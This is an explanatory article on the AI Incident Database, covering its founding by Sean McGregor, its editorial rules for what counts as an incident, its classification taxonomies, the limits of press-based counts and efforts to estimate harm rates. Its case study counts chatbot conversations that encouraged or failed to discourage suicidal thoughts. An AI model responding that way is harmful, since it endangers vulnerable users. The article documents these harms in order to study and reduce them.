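# What the AI Incident Database's Founders Say Past Failures Reveal About Future AI Risk

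## How the database began and what it counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly harmed or nearly harmed someone or something. Its entries include wrongful arrests after false facial recognition matches, robotaxi collisions, cloned voices in extortion calls and invented citations in court filings. Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the work in 2018, and the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs the catalogue.

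Incidents in this sense are events that have already happened. Many people worry most about AI dangers that have not yet occurred, such as thousands of deaths or the collapse of systems on which a whole society depends. Can people learn anything about dangers of that size from a list of past failures, and what do those who keep the list think? The AIID has published no official position on catastrophic risk. The sources are scattered papers, talks, blog posts and editorial rules, each with its own authors.

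### Origins and governance

In 2018, according to TechTalks' *The AI Incident Database wants to improve the safety of machine learning*, members of the Partnership on AI were discussing an "AI failure taxonomy", a consistent way to classify failures, but nobody had a collection of failures to classify. The Partnership is a nonprofit that AI researchers at six large technology companies founded in 2016, and it later grew to more than fifty member organisations. McGregor represented one of its nonprofit members, the XPRIZE Foundation, which runs prize competitions. He knew of the databases that archive aviation accidents, and at a Partnership meeting he committed to building one for AI. In a talk at NIST, the US standards agency, he recalled that the first version was "a humble spreadsheet" (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). The Partnership's own account, *Tracking When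 AI Systems Fail*, puts less weight on McGregor's commitment and traces the project to the needs of the Partnership's research community.

The database opened to the public in November 2020. McGregor wrote the Partnership on AI's launch announcement, *When AI Systems Fail*, and was the sole author of the paper that introduced the system. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argues for recording failures so that companies stop repeating them. It also describes the Partnership's internal politics. Companies and civil society groups shared control of the Partnership and found it hard to agree on norms. One working group considered endorsing a Google competition meant to combat bias in computer vision, but gave up because members disagreed about whether anyone should be improving computer vision for use on people at all. McGregor therefore built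 the database to hold documents and identification numbers, and left outside groups to add their own taxonomies of labels. Because he designed it to have no narrative of its own, the database is unlikely to contain an official position on catastrophe.

The project left the Partnership in 2022. That March, the AI Incident Database announced in *Join the Responsible AI Collaborative Founding Staff* (2022) that funding had grown fivefold and that the new Collaborative was hiring. Schwartz (2022) reported in *RAIC Holds First All-Hands Meeting* that by July the Collaborative had a full staff, spread across California, Rhode Island, Uruguay and Vietnam. Neama Dadkhahnikoo, a long-time volunteer, became executive director. In February 2024, the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, took over development of the software. The Collaborative remained steward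 of the data under terms its board set out in *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024). The four engineers on the Collaborative's 2022 staff list are now listed under the institute.

The AI Incident Database's *About* page lists three voting board members: Patrick Hall of George Washington University, Heather Frase of the AI testing firm Veraitech, and Kristian Hammond of Northwestern University. McGregor is executive director and a non-voting emeritus board member. Daniel Atherton, who holds a doctorate in English and teaches at Georgetown, is lead editor. Anyone may submit material, but the site credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor, Khoa Lam, with 93.

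Strictly speaking, the database has one founder, McGregor. Both Schwartz and the author's note to McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, call him that. Others helped to shape the database. Jingying Yang and Christine Custis contributed from the Partnership's staff. Catherine Olsson, Roman Yampolskiy, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall had each been keeping lists of AI failures, which went into the first dataset. Zachary Arnold and Helen Toner, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre, also helped. Arnold contributed to the first criteria for what counts as an incident, and Toner helped to gather cases and is now an emeritus board member. These people's involvement doesn't show what they think about future AI, because someone can contribute a list of news links without having a theory of what the links mean.

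The same caution applies to funding. Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant to the Collaborative and placed it within its focus area of potential risks from advanced AI. An older page of the AI Incident Database lists Kit Harris, a grant adviser, as the Collaborative's contact at the philanthropic advisory group Longview. Harris attended the board as an observer and gave strategic advice. This is evidence about the funders' interests but doesn't establish what McGregor or the editors believe.

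### Why "incident"

McGregor's NIST slides explain how the database settled on the word "incidents" by eliminating other terms. "Accidents", "failures" and "malfunctions" would have excluded intentional harms, such as deepfake scams. "Vulnerabilities", "threats" and "hazards" were "not event-y", since they describe conditions rather than events. McGregor rejected "catastrophes", "misuse", "recalls" and "crashes" as "too specific".

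The objection to the word "catastrophes" was that it names only one sort of event, and the spreadsheet needed a word for many sorts. The slides don't describe catastrophes as out of scope or unlikely.

The word "incident" has a different meaning in aviation, where McGregor found his model. In aviation, an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but it is an accident if it burns them. The AIID doesn't make this distinction. It lists a pedestrian's death under an autonomous car as an incident, along with a graduation ceremony in Arizona at which an automated name reader reportedly skipped some students. A disaster that killed thousands would also be listed as an incident and numbered in the same series.

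### How a submission becomes an incident

Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out the current rules in the second version of the editors' handbook, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, dated 1 October 2026. They distinguish reports from incidents, which casual users often confuse. A report is a single published document, usually a news article but sometimes a court filing or a regulator's notice. An incident is the editors' own short account of the event that one or more reports describe. When the database launched, for example, Incident 3, the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX 8 airliner, had 18 reports attached.

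An editor who receives a submission first files the document as a report, then searches for an existing incident that covers the same event. If there is one, the report joins it. Later lawsuits, recalls and official inquiries normally join it too. If there is none, the editor works through five questions:

- Did a specific event, or a traceable series of them, take place?
- Does the source identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
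- Did the system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near harm, beyond ordinary inconvenience?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

For the third question, editors use a but-for test as a rule of thumb. They ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system need not be the only or main cause. An event that passes gets a number, a date, a cautiously worded title and a description of about 500 characters. The editor also names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer and the harmed parties where the sources allow it, but does not rule on whether the allegations are true.

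This procedure leads to the formal definition of an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and implicates an AI system. The term "AI system" is broad here. The Batch's *Cataloging AI Gone Wrong* noted at the launch that the database included deterministic algorithms such as the 737 MAX's flight control software, which involved no machine learning.

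*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) illustrates near harm with Incident 8, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and would have hurt someone had the surroundings been slightly different. The 2026 guide adds that whatever prevented the harm must be independent of the system. It is a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down. The database therefore usually won't count a close call as an incident if a built-in safeguard stopped it, even if the close call was instructive.

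Atherton and McGregor state that harm need not be catastrophic to qualify. A court filing that was later corrected may be enough, but a chatbot outage that only annoys users is not. Applying the threshold has always involved judgement. According to the Mozilla Foundation, another of the Collaborative's funders, staff and volunteers debated whether a joke could count as AI harm after a fake image of Pope Francis in a designer puffer jacket fooled thousands of people.

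The guide's exclusions bear more directly on future dangers. By default, the guide does not count forecasts, thought experiments or speculative scenarios as incidents. It also excludes benchmark failures and model errors that stay within testing, and demonstrations of security weaknesses that nobody has exploited. An editor may make an exception only if the source also documents a concrete event that meets the tests for cause and harm.

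### Issues, variants and the checkpoint example

Two years after the launch, the database had a backlog of submissions that described real dangers but no event. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed a second tier for these, called issues. An issue is a harm that somebody attributes to an AI system but that has not yet happened or come to light. They took the idea from computer security, which distinguishes a known weakness in web server software from a case where a particular server exposes private data. People should be able to fix the weakness before any data is exposed.

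Their main example was facial recognition at checkpoints. The AIID had received at least nine reports that Israeli security forces were using such systems on Palestinians. The editors had not admitted them as an incident because no report identified a Palestinian whom the software had mistaken for someone else. The system's mere existence could be said to infringe rights to privacy and non-discrimination, but that argument is hard to support under the but-for test, because Palestinians may also argue that the harms imposed by the checkpoint's human operators would remain without the software. If the database could only accept reports as incidents or reject them, it would have lost these reports. As issues, they could stay on file until an identified error made them evidence for an incident.

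If every misidentification at the checkpoints did come to light, entering each as a new incident would soon overwhelm the editors and add little, since the same system would be failing in the same way and harming the same population. McGregor and colleagues called such repeats variants, meaning incidents that share the causes and systems of a known incident and produce similar harms. A variant would take the original incident's number plus a suffix. They also applied the category to text and image generators, because these can produce thousands of incidents that nobody reports.

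The database still uses both categories, issues and variants, with adjustments. Paeth and colleagues describe issues as often being "incidents waiting to happen" and planned to align them with the "hazards" of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, but the 2026 guide still uses the word "issue". For variants, the guide lets editors open a separate incident where merging would hide distinct actors, places or consequences. Many similar-looking events have their own incident numbers. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists separate entries for Waymo robotaxis that reportedly drove onto light-rail tracks in Phoenix, blocked an ambulance in Austin and entered a flooded road in San Antonio.

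Some harms fit none of these units well. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false accusations of fraud against many families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. It is unclear when the faulty component entered the process or when the harm ended, and the scandal could count as one incident or as one for each family. Harms spread thinly across a society are even harder to count. In 2024 the editors still indexed these as incidents. The 2026 guide looks stricter, because evidence of an aggregate risk or a statistical disparity counts only as an issue until somebody can point to specific events. A slow, diffuse harm could therefore become serious before the database listed it as an incident.

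### Size

One incident can have many reports, so the database has far more reports than incidents. An early TechTalks article confused the two, crediting the database with more than 1,000 incidents when it had that many reports and fewer than a tenth as many incidents. The figures below are labeled as either incidents or reports. The late 2025 figure comes from a Virginia Commonwealth University blog post, *The AI Incident Database* (2025).

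| Date | Incidents | Reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | 77 | 1,174 | The Batch |
| November 2022 | over 300 | over 2,000 | McGregor and colleagues |
| September 2024 | over 750 | over 3,000 | Paeth and colleagues |
| November 2025 | over 1,200 | not given | VCU |
| May 2026 | not given | 6,173 | McGregor |

The average number of reports per incident fell from about fifteen at launch to about four by 2024. The early collection was thus a small set of heavily covered stories, and much of the later growth came from events that received little press coverage.

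Atherton's roundup counted 148 new incidents between May and July 2026, nearly twice the size of the whole collection in 2020, which brought the numbering to 1618. A later page on the AI Incident Database's site, *Large language model developers*, includes an Incident 1783. The true count is probably somewhat lower, because editors retire identification numbers when they merge duplicates. The numbers follow the order of entry, not the date of the event. Incident 1546, added in mid-2026, concerns a February 2023 earthquake in Turkey, when Google's phone alert system reportedly underestimated the shock and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

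## McGregor's case for recording failures so that they are not repeated

McGregor built the catalogue mainly for people who are about to release an AI product and want to know how similar products have failed. He starts his 2020 paper from the premise that even well-meaning developers fail to imagine everything that can go wrong once people use their systems. They could learn from other developers' mistakes, but in 2020 the field had no formal way to do so. Developers had to page through long lists of links kept by individuals such as Olsson, hoping to find a relevant case, and companies therefore kept repeating each other's mistakes. With a searchable archive, they could find out before release "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system".

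McGregor also expected the archive to help employees persuade colleagues to take precautions, since they could send a link to a past incident. Technology firms are known for moving fast without weighing every bad outcome, and a firm that has seen the list can no longer claim it didn't know the risks.

His first example is a product manager planning a recommender system for children. The manager searches the database and finds Incident 1, in which YouTube Kids recommended inappropriate content. Because the manager is still deciding what the product must do, the design can easily take the incident into account. McGregor expects it to lead to new requirements for the technology, marketing and content moderation. The example is hypothetical, and it assumes that the manager thinks to search, finds the right case and has the authority to act on it.

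The other intended users are risk officers, engineers and researchers. A risk officer at a social network about to launch automatic translation would find the case of a user who was arrested after "good morning" was translated as "attack them". McGregor thought no technology could rule out such errors at the time, but the network could label machine translations clearly. An engineer working on a self-driving car would learn of a woman in China whom an automated system shamed for jaywalking because her picture was on the side of a bus. The engineer should then include pictures of people in the car's safety tests, even though the original failure did not involve driving. Researchers would track classes of incident over time, such as those involving the police.

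### Aviation records and the list of software flaws

McGregor's main model is aviation, where the US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public database that people can search by weather, aircraft, phase of flight and other details. He cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970, which he attributes to decades of improvements in safety systems and training. He credits the industry's habit of studying its own failures only "in part" for the safety of flying, and does not estimate how large that part is.

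Aviation records also contain much more than the AIID's entries. Expert investigators examine a crash for technical and human causes, and their findings go into the aviation database, while the AIID's editors rely mostly on the press. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, point out that news stories seldom give developers enough technical detail to avoid the same error. They also describe an exception. After a self-driving car killed a pedestrian for the first time, public agencies investigated and published their findings, and the researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from reports on the crash, some of them organisational or cultural. This suggests that the aviation model can work for AI when somebody pays for an investigation, but that rarely happens.

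McGregor concedes a second difference in the paper: aviation accidents happen in a well-defined setting, whereas people can use AI anywhere. Labels from outside groups can help classify an unfamiliar event, but a lesson from a hospital may still be of little use to a bank. In Into AI Safety's *Sobering Up on AI Progress w/ Dr. Sean McGregor*, a podcast interview from late 2025, he saw some value in the variety. AI systems often fail when somebody moves them to an unfamiliar setting, so people learn something from each new setting. He wanted specialists in each field to keep their own incident records and share them, with the AIID as a catch-all that connects them.

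His other model, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, is a public register of known security flaws in software. It held 141,076 entries in 2020. It serves every industry, so in that respect it is a closer match for AI than aviation is. McGregor borrowed its use of identification numbers for the AIID. When everybody refers to a flaw by the same number, one group can rate its severity and another can write software to fix it without having to agree on anything else. However, a CVE entry identifies a flaw in a particular product, which the maker can often repair, but an AIID entry identifies a harm, and people outside the company often don't know what flaw caused it.

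### What the argument predicts

McGregor's argument implies only that known kinds of failure will recur while developers lack a shared record of them, and will recur less often among developers who consult one.

Failures do recur. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, list several pairs of similar incidents. Google's software tagged Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled videos of Black men as primates in 2021. Microsoft's chatbot Tay repeated hate speech in 2016, and four years later a South Korean start-up's chatbot used offensive language with LGBTQ and disabled people. But these pairs don't show that ignorance of the first failure caused the second. The Google case was notorious, and the AIID had opened by the time of the Meta case. A company may know about a failure and still repeat it because preventing it is difficult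 or expensive.

Recording failures offers no way to stop a kind of failure that nobody has seen before. McGregor accepted this in the interview, saying that safety workers may be unable to prevent every bad thing from happening once, "but you should work to make it not ...". That standard is reasonable for a mistranslated greeting, but much less so for a failure that could kill thousands of people the first time it happens.

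### Benchmarks, audits and liability

Much of McGregor's other work is about finding faults before they do harm. One approach is to improve benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. He thinks the field is "drunk on progress". Developers optimise their systems for the tests, which then stop being useful as measurements. Holding back some of the test data does not solve the problem, because the held-back data still resembles the training data, and safety depends on how a system performs in conditions that the training data did not cover.

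BenchRisk, a project McGregor presented in the interview, applies risk management to benchmarks. Its assessors look for ways a benchmark could mislead someone who relies on it. If a benchmark's authors claim it shows whether a chatbot will refuse to help arsonists, an assessor would ask, among other things, whether the test questions resemble those a real arsonist would type. The benchmark must also remain informative when developers train against it, or its authors must keep supplying new questions. Jacob Haimes, the podcast's host, doubted that authors would score their own benchmarks, since they almost never use existing documentation schemes. McGregor replied that very few benchmarks even aim to support real decisions, and that BenchRisk gives those that do a way to show they meet a higher standard.

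McGregor is also founding lead research engineer at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that is working out how outsiders should audit the most advanced AI systems. Its approach is based on financial auditing, in which an independent firm checks whether a company's accounts are accurate. An AI auditor might check a developer's claims about whether a system can carry out large-scale cyberattacks, ideally before an attack happens. McGregor said that nobody had yet adequately defined the profession of AI auditor, and noted that accountants have had double-entry bookkeeping for centuries while large language models had existed for about five years.

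Tests and audits help only if companies have a reason to act on the results. McGregor looks to liability and insurance to provide that reason, rather than goodwill, because companies, he told Into AI Safety, have "really great immune systems" that protect the pursuit of profit. When insurers began to exclude AI risks from their policies, he called it an excellent development, because the risk then falls on the organisations whose decisions create it. He also criticised Section 230, the US law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. He granted that it had brought many benefits, but thought it had removed a pressure that the market could have responded to.

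### Whether reading about incidents changes behaviour

Feffer and colleagues studied the AIID's effect on a graduate class on the ethics of AI. In an 80-minute session, each student read summaries of ten incidents and examined one closely. Teams of four then looked for an incident that the database lacked and submitted it. Thirty-six students answered at least one of the questionnaires given before and after, and 30 answered both, but the study had no control group.

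Two thirds of the students reported that the exercise increased their motivation for the course, and the rest reported no change. The researchers also asked which value was most urgent to address in AI. Among the 30 students who answered both times, the number choosing safety rose from 9 to 12 and the number choosing accountability from 3 to 6, while fairness fell from 9 to 6. Two statistical tests gave p-values of 0.22 and 0.34, so chance could easily explain the shifts, although a sample this small can reliably detect only large effects. Two of the researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledged that students may have felt obliged to support the study.

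Even a clear result would only have shown students' attitudes within three days of a class, whereas McGregor's argument is about what people do at work. Some students' comments suggest a gap between attitudes and actions. They still thought that engineers should prevent harm, but the database had not given them a better idea of how to do so. One suspected that many engineers had known about the risks and done nothing until the press took an interest.

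Research on working developers supports the same conclusion. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who build software on top of existing AI models, surveyed 86 practitioners and compared their concerns with 874 incidents from the AIID. The developers generally knew how AI can fail, but their precautions were often inadequate, especially when they were preparing a project and choosing a model. They complained mainly about a lack of concrete guidance. The study did not test whether consulting the database helps, and it left out fields such as aviation, where strict safety engineering is already compulsory. Still, it weakens the first step of McGregor's argument, because if developers can already imagine the failures, a longer list of them will help less than instructions on what to do.

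Richards and colleagues studied how organisations respond to incidents. Since 2023 the AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from the developer or deployer. In March 2025, 48 of the database's 962 incidents had tagged responses, for a total of 163. Only five of those responses met the database's definition. Most of the others recorded what victims, campaigners or legislators had done, or quoted a company's reply to a journalist. The five included Microsoft's blog post about Tay and a report from the operator of a security robot that had collided with a 16-month-old boy. The companies promised to learn but gave almost no technical detail about what had gone wrong or what they would change.

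A company can fix a fault without announcing it, so these numbers are evidence only of public silence. That silence is still a problem for McGregor's argument, because other companies cannot learn from a repair they never hear about. Some incidents provoked a strong public reaction. After reports that AI-generated nude images of pupils had circulated at a high school in New Jersey, parents organised, one pupil campaigned in Washington, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill against such images. In that case, the pressure came from families and the press. Richards and colleagues conclude that the AIID has fallen short of its original aim and is more useful as a record of who does and doesn't answer for harm.

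### The network that did not appear

McGregor chose the name "Responsible AI Collaborative" because he expected companies and governments to collect incidents themselves and share them. In June 2026 he wrote that this network "has not materialized in the way we hoped".

McGregor blames the law for much of companies' reluctance to record their failures. Companies understand their own failures best, but a written account of a harm is useful to anyone who wants to sue over it, and a court can order a company to hand over its internal records. He points to a trial in March 2026 in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction, with roughly two thousand similar lawsuits waiting on the outcome. Many companies still collect user complaints, bug reports and notes on flaws in their models, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

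McGregor earlier praised liability, but the threat of a lawsuit gives a company a reason not to write down how its product fails, as well as a reason to make it safer. Aviation avoids this problem, in McGregor's account, with a blameless culture in which people report failures because they expect the industry to learn from them instead of punishing anyone. He says that AI does not yet have such a culture. In the meantime, he advises companies to collect incidents internally and let their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. He is working with the organisation Arcadia Impact on how to do this. The approach could stop a company from repeating its own mistakes, but unlike the shared record that the 2020 argument envisaged for the whole field, it would do little for competitors, who would never see the incidents.

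McGregor advises governments to begin by collecting reports of security incidents, such as attacks on AI systems. Governments have decades of experience with lists like the CVE, and companies and the public generally accept that such lists serve their interests. Data on harmful products is more contentious because it can expose powerful companies to lawsuits. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and publish such data, and opponents still contest that authority. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require companies to report only the most serious or safety-critical incidents. McGregor hopes governments will broaden their collections once they have the capacity, since a collection limited to security incidents would miss many of the harms he built the AIID to record, including the YouTube Kids case.

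He sees a promising start in H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, which Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced on 18 June 2026. The bill directs NIST to set up a voluntary programme for reporting AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, with common definitions and a national database, according to House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. It therefore covers more than security, though a voluntary programme would not by itself remove the legal risk that keeps companies from disclosing failures. The House Science Committee approved the bill on 25 June as part of a package described in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according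 to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

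## What the taxonomies and the counts can show

The editors decide which events enter the AIID, but under McGregor's 2020 design, outside groups do most of the interpretation through their taxonomies. When the first complete set of labels appeared, McGregor wrote in *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* (2021) that the database "does not offer one canonical source of truth", because reasonable people may have good reasons to classify the same event differently. He added that the editors' job was to provide the infrastructure for scholarship, not to be its main source.

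Several taxonomies can therefore cover one incident without replacing each other. One group may label a robotaxi collision by who was hurt and another by which component failed, and users can search by either. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three: one from CSET, one for systems' goals, methods and failures (GMF), and one from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which records, among other things, whether a human or an AI was responsible. McGregor co-wrote the GMF taxonomy, so not all of the interpretation comes from outsiders.

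### The CSET taxonomy

CSET researchers and Georgetown students applied the first version, in 2021, to every incident then in the database. They recorded the type of harm, the sector, the system's autonomy, whether anyone died and whether the event was an accident. They also graded severity. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page covers 100 incidents and defines the grades roughly as follows:

| Grade | Meaning | Incidents |
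|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor inconvenience or expense, easily remedied | 46 |
| Minor | Limited damage to property, social stability, politics or civil liberties | 19 |
| Moderate | Non-fatal injuries, or a material effect on money, property, politics or liberties | 12 |
| Severe | A few deaths or grave injuries, or significant regional or national disruption | 6 |
| Critical | Many deaths, or serious national or global disruption | not shown |
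| Unclear | Too little information | 16 |

Every grade from Minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. The highest grade, "Critical", doesn't specify a number of deaths, so a crash that killed hundreds would get the same grade as a disaster that killed millions. The listed grades cover 99 of the 100 incidents. The site shows at most five labels per field, so the remaining incident may be graded Critical. Annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, but at most seven can be graded Severe or Critical, so they must have graded at least one fatal incident lower or as unclear.

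*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) introduced a second version of CSET's taxonomy, which separates tangible from intangible harm. Tangible harm is something a third party can observe and verify, such as an injury, a financial loss or damage to property. The intangible harms CSET chose to track are harmful content, discrimination against protected groups, and violations of rights or democratic norms.

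Annotators also record whether tangible harm occurred, nearly occurred or could occur later. Suppose a self-driving car fails to recognise a red light. If it hits a pedestrian, that is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps out of the way, it is a near miss. If the junction is empty, it is an issue, because the same fault could hurt somebody later. CSET does not make these distinctions for intangible harm, where the boundaries are less clear and press reports seldom give enough detail. Annotators also disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. For example, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following an official's bald head instead of the ball, which might count as emotional distress or only as a disappointing broadcast.

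The 2023 version has no severity scale. Annotators record details such as the number of people injured, but Hoffmann and Frase left the grading of severity and spread to future work. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, a later and separate project, uses a large language model to rate the severity of AIID incidents from "Negligible" to "Catastrophic" in 13 categories of harm, ten of them based on CSET's. It rates incidents one at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

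CSET's definition of AI is also narrower than the AIID's. It excludes rule-based and statistical software, including a formula for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients for decades. The 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, would probably be excluded too. The choice of definition can change the results considerably. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 6 of the 15 incidents in education meet CSET's definition of AI harm, compared with 21 of the 28 in transport.

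### Inferring causes with the GMF taxonomy

CSET's labels mainly describe the harm and its setting. The GMF taxonomy is meant to explain why the system failed, which outsiders seldom know. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) ask annotators to start with the system's goal, which is nearly always clear, then identify its method and finally the technical cause of the failure. "Open source" here means publicly known incidents, not open code. Annotators mark a label "known" if they are nearly certain of it and "potential" if they only think it likely. They link each label to passages in the reports and explain their reasoning so that others can revise the label.

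Pittaras and McGregor illustrate the procedure with Incident 72, in which a man was arrested over a mistranslated "good morning" on Facebook. The annotator first assigns the goal "Translation", which is known from the reports, and then looks up other incidents with that goal. The database now has several, including gender bias in Google Translate and an offensive Facebook translation concerning the Thai king's birthday. These cases and general technical knowledge help the annotator guess how the system worked.

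An annotator relying on press coverage might label the method as a neural network trained on pairs of translated sentences. They would mark that label "potential", then look for past failures of systems with the same goal and method. One plausible cause is "distributional bias", meaning that the training text may have contained too few examples of the way this man wrote. That label would also be "potential" unless the company released evidence about the fault. The labels do not cover the police officers who trusted the translation, even though they decided to make the arrest. Pittaras and McGregor acknowledge that incidents usually have organisational causes as well as technical ones, and planned to add other perspectives later.

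In the pilot, machine learning researchers and engineers labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the database. They marked 51.32% of their labels as only "potential". The average incident had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. If all the goals were known, about 61% of the method and cause labels must have been "potential". The high number of causes per incident could mean that failures have several causes, or that annotators could not choose between rival explanations.

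Labelling by hand is slow. According to Paeth and colleagues, by 2024, 214 of more than 750 incidents had CSET labels and 188 had GMF labels, so a pattern found in either set may not hold for the rest of the database. Language models can classify more reported incidents, and *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that uses one, but the tool still has only the information in the reports.

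Some incidents involve no technical failure. A deepfake generator that produces a convincing fake has worked as designed, and the harm comes from what somebody does with the result. Paeth and colleagues therefore say that annotators need not apply GMF to deepfakes, or to harms to society that nobody attributes to a malfunction. CSET's taxonomy can include such cases because it requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm, but not a fault. The gap in GMF's coverage is large, since the database had 296 deepfake incidents by September 2025, about a quarter of the total.

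### What never reaches the database

The editors acknowledge that they depend mainly on press reports, and so learn about events that journalists consider newsworthy. In March 2023, more than 99% of the reports were in English, according to Hoffmann and Frase. McGregor warned in 2021 that staff at the Partnership's member organisations had supplied much of the early data, which helped to put Google, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft among the companies with the most incidents. A company's rank by number of incidents is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous its products are. Even so, more than half of the incidents involved systems from much smaller organisations.

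Better reporting would fill only some of the gaps. Paeth and colleagues distinguish facts that outsiders cannot obtain from facts that nobody can. A developer may know which model was running, but customers may have altered it, or the logs may be missing. It may also be impossible to tell whether the harm would have happened without the AI system, even if companies are legally required to report everything they know.

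One of the editors' examples of harm to a whole society is Incident 348, in which YouTube allegedly recommended more election fraud videos to people who already doubted the election result. The recommendations may have damaged political life, but it is hard to identify any one viewer they injured. The editors say such incidents are perhaps the hardest to analyse and compare with others.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a database as a series of filters. Somebody must notice the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. The losses multiply, so if half of all cases passed each of these six filters, to take an invented figure, only one in 64 would reach the database. A chatbot's shocking reply to an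 American user is much more likely to get through than a case in which a credit-scoring system quietly penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country.

Incident totals also depend on how incidents are counted. Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. The OECD's system may count one event as several if articles about it appear more than four days apart, and it sometimes includes general stories about a trend. The AIID's human editors remove more of these duplicates, but they rely on volunteers for submissions.

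### Why a rising count is not a rising rate

The number of reported incidents can rise because AI causes more harm per use, because people use it more, or because journalists and volunteers report a larger share of the harm. To distinguish the first cause from the second, analysts need to measure exposure, meaning how much people use the technology.

If self-driving cars had 100 crashes in 10 million miles one year and 150 crashes in 30 million miles the next, the number of crashes would rise by half. But driving would be safer per mile, because the rate would fall from 10 to 5 crashes per million miles.

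Real crash figures for automated vehicles show a similar pattern. Companies must report certain crashes to the US road safety regulator, which recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Most involved property damage rather than injury. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that these vehicles drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4.

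The mileage is the less reliable figure in this calculation. The researchers found no source for the 2025 total, so they estimated it from Waymo's announcements and the average of two estimates of its share of the industry, 49% and 68%. Using either share alone would also give a lower crash rate than in 2024, so the direction of the trend seems fairly secure. The trend doesn't show whether the cars are safer than human drivers.

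### Estimating current harm

McGregor has spent part of 2026 trying to turn incident records into estimates of this sort. In his NIST talk, he asked whether a technology is becoming safer "on a 'miles traveled basis'". He also called for measures that "nowcast" AI harm, which means estimating its present level from late and incomplete reports, and concluded that this is possible "but also super hard". The talk drew on two papers he co-wrote with members of Arcadia Impact's AI governance taskforce and others.

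One of them is the paper by Mengesha and colleagues. An analyst using their method first writes a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods, using official figures if they exist, indirect evidence if they don't, and expert judgement as a last resort. If the plausible range is too wide, the analyst gives no estimate. Otherwise the result falls into one of four classes:

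- **Escalating:** exposure is stable or rising, and harm per use is rising.
- **Mitigating:** exposure is rising, but harm per use is stable or falling.
- **Concentrating:** exposure is falling, but harm per use is stable or rising.
- **Receding:** exposure is stable or falling, and harm per use is falling.

These classes describe trends, not size, and a "mitigating" harm can still be large and growing.

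The self-driving figures were classified as "mitigating", with a probability of 91%. The main case study, on chatbots and self-harm, had much poorer data. The researchers wanted to know how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts, or failed to discourage them, when US users sought support. The AIID had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but these counts didn't show the true scale because some entries described individual deaths and others covered whole platforms. The implied number of harmful conversations jumped from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025.

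They therefore turned to OpenAI's published figures. The company had reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and how often its models responded well in tests. The researchers applied these numbers to all major chatbots. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and those with a bad response from 2.4 million to 4 million. Harm grew more slowly than use, so they also classed this case as "mitigating", though with a probability of only 59%.

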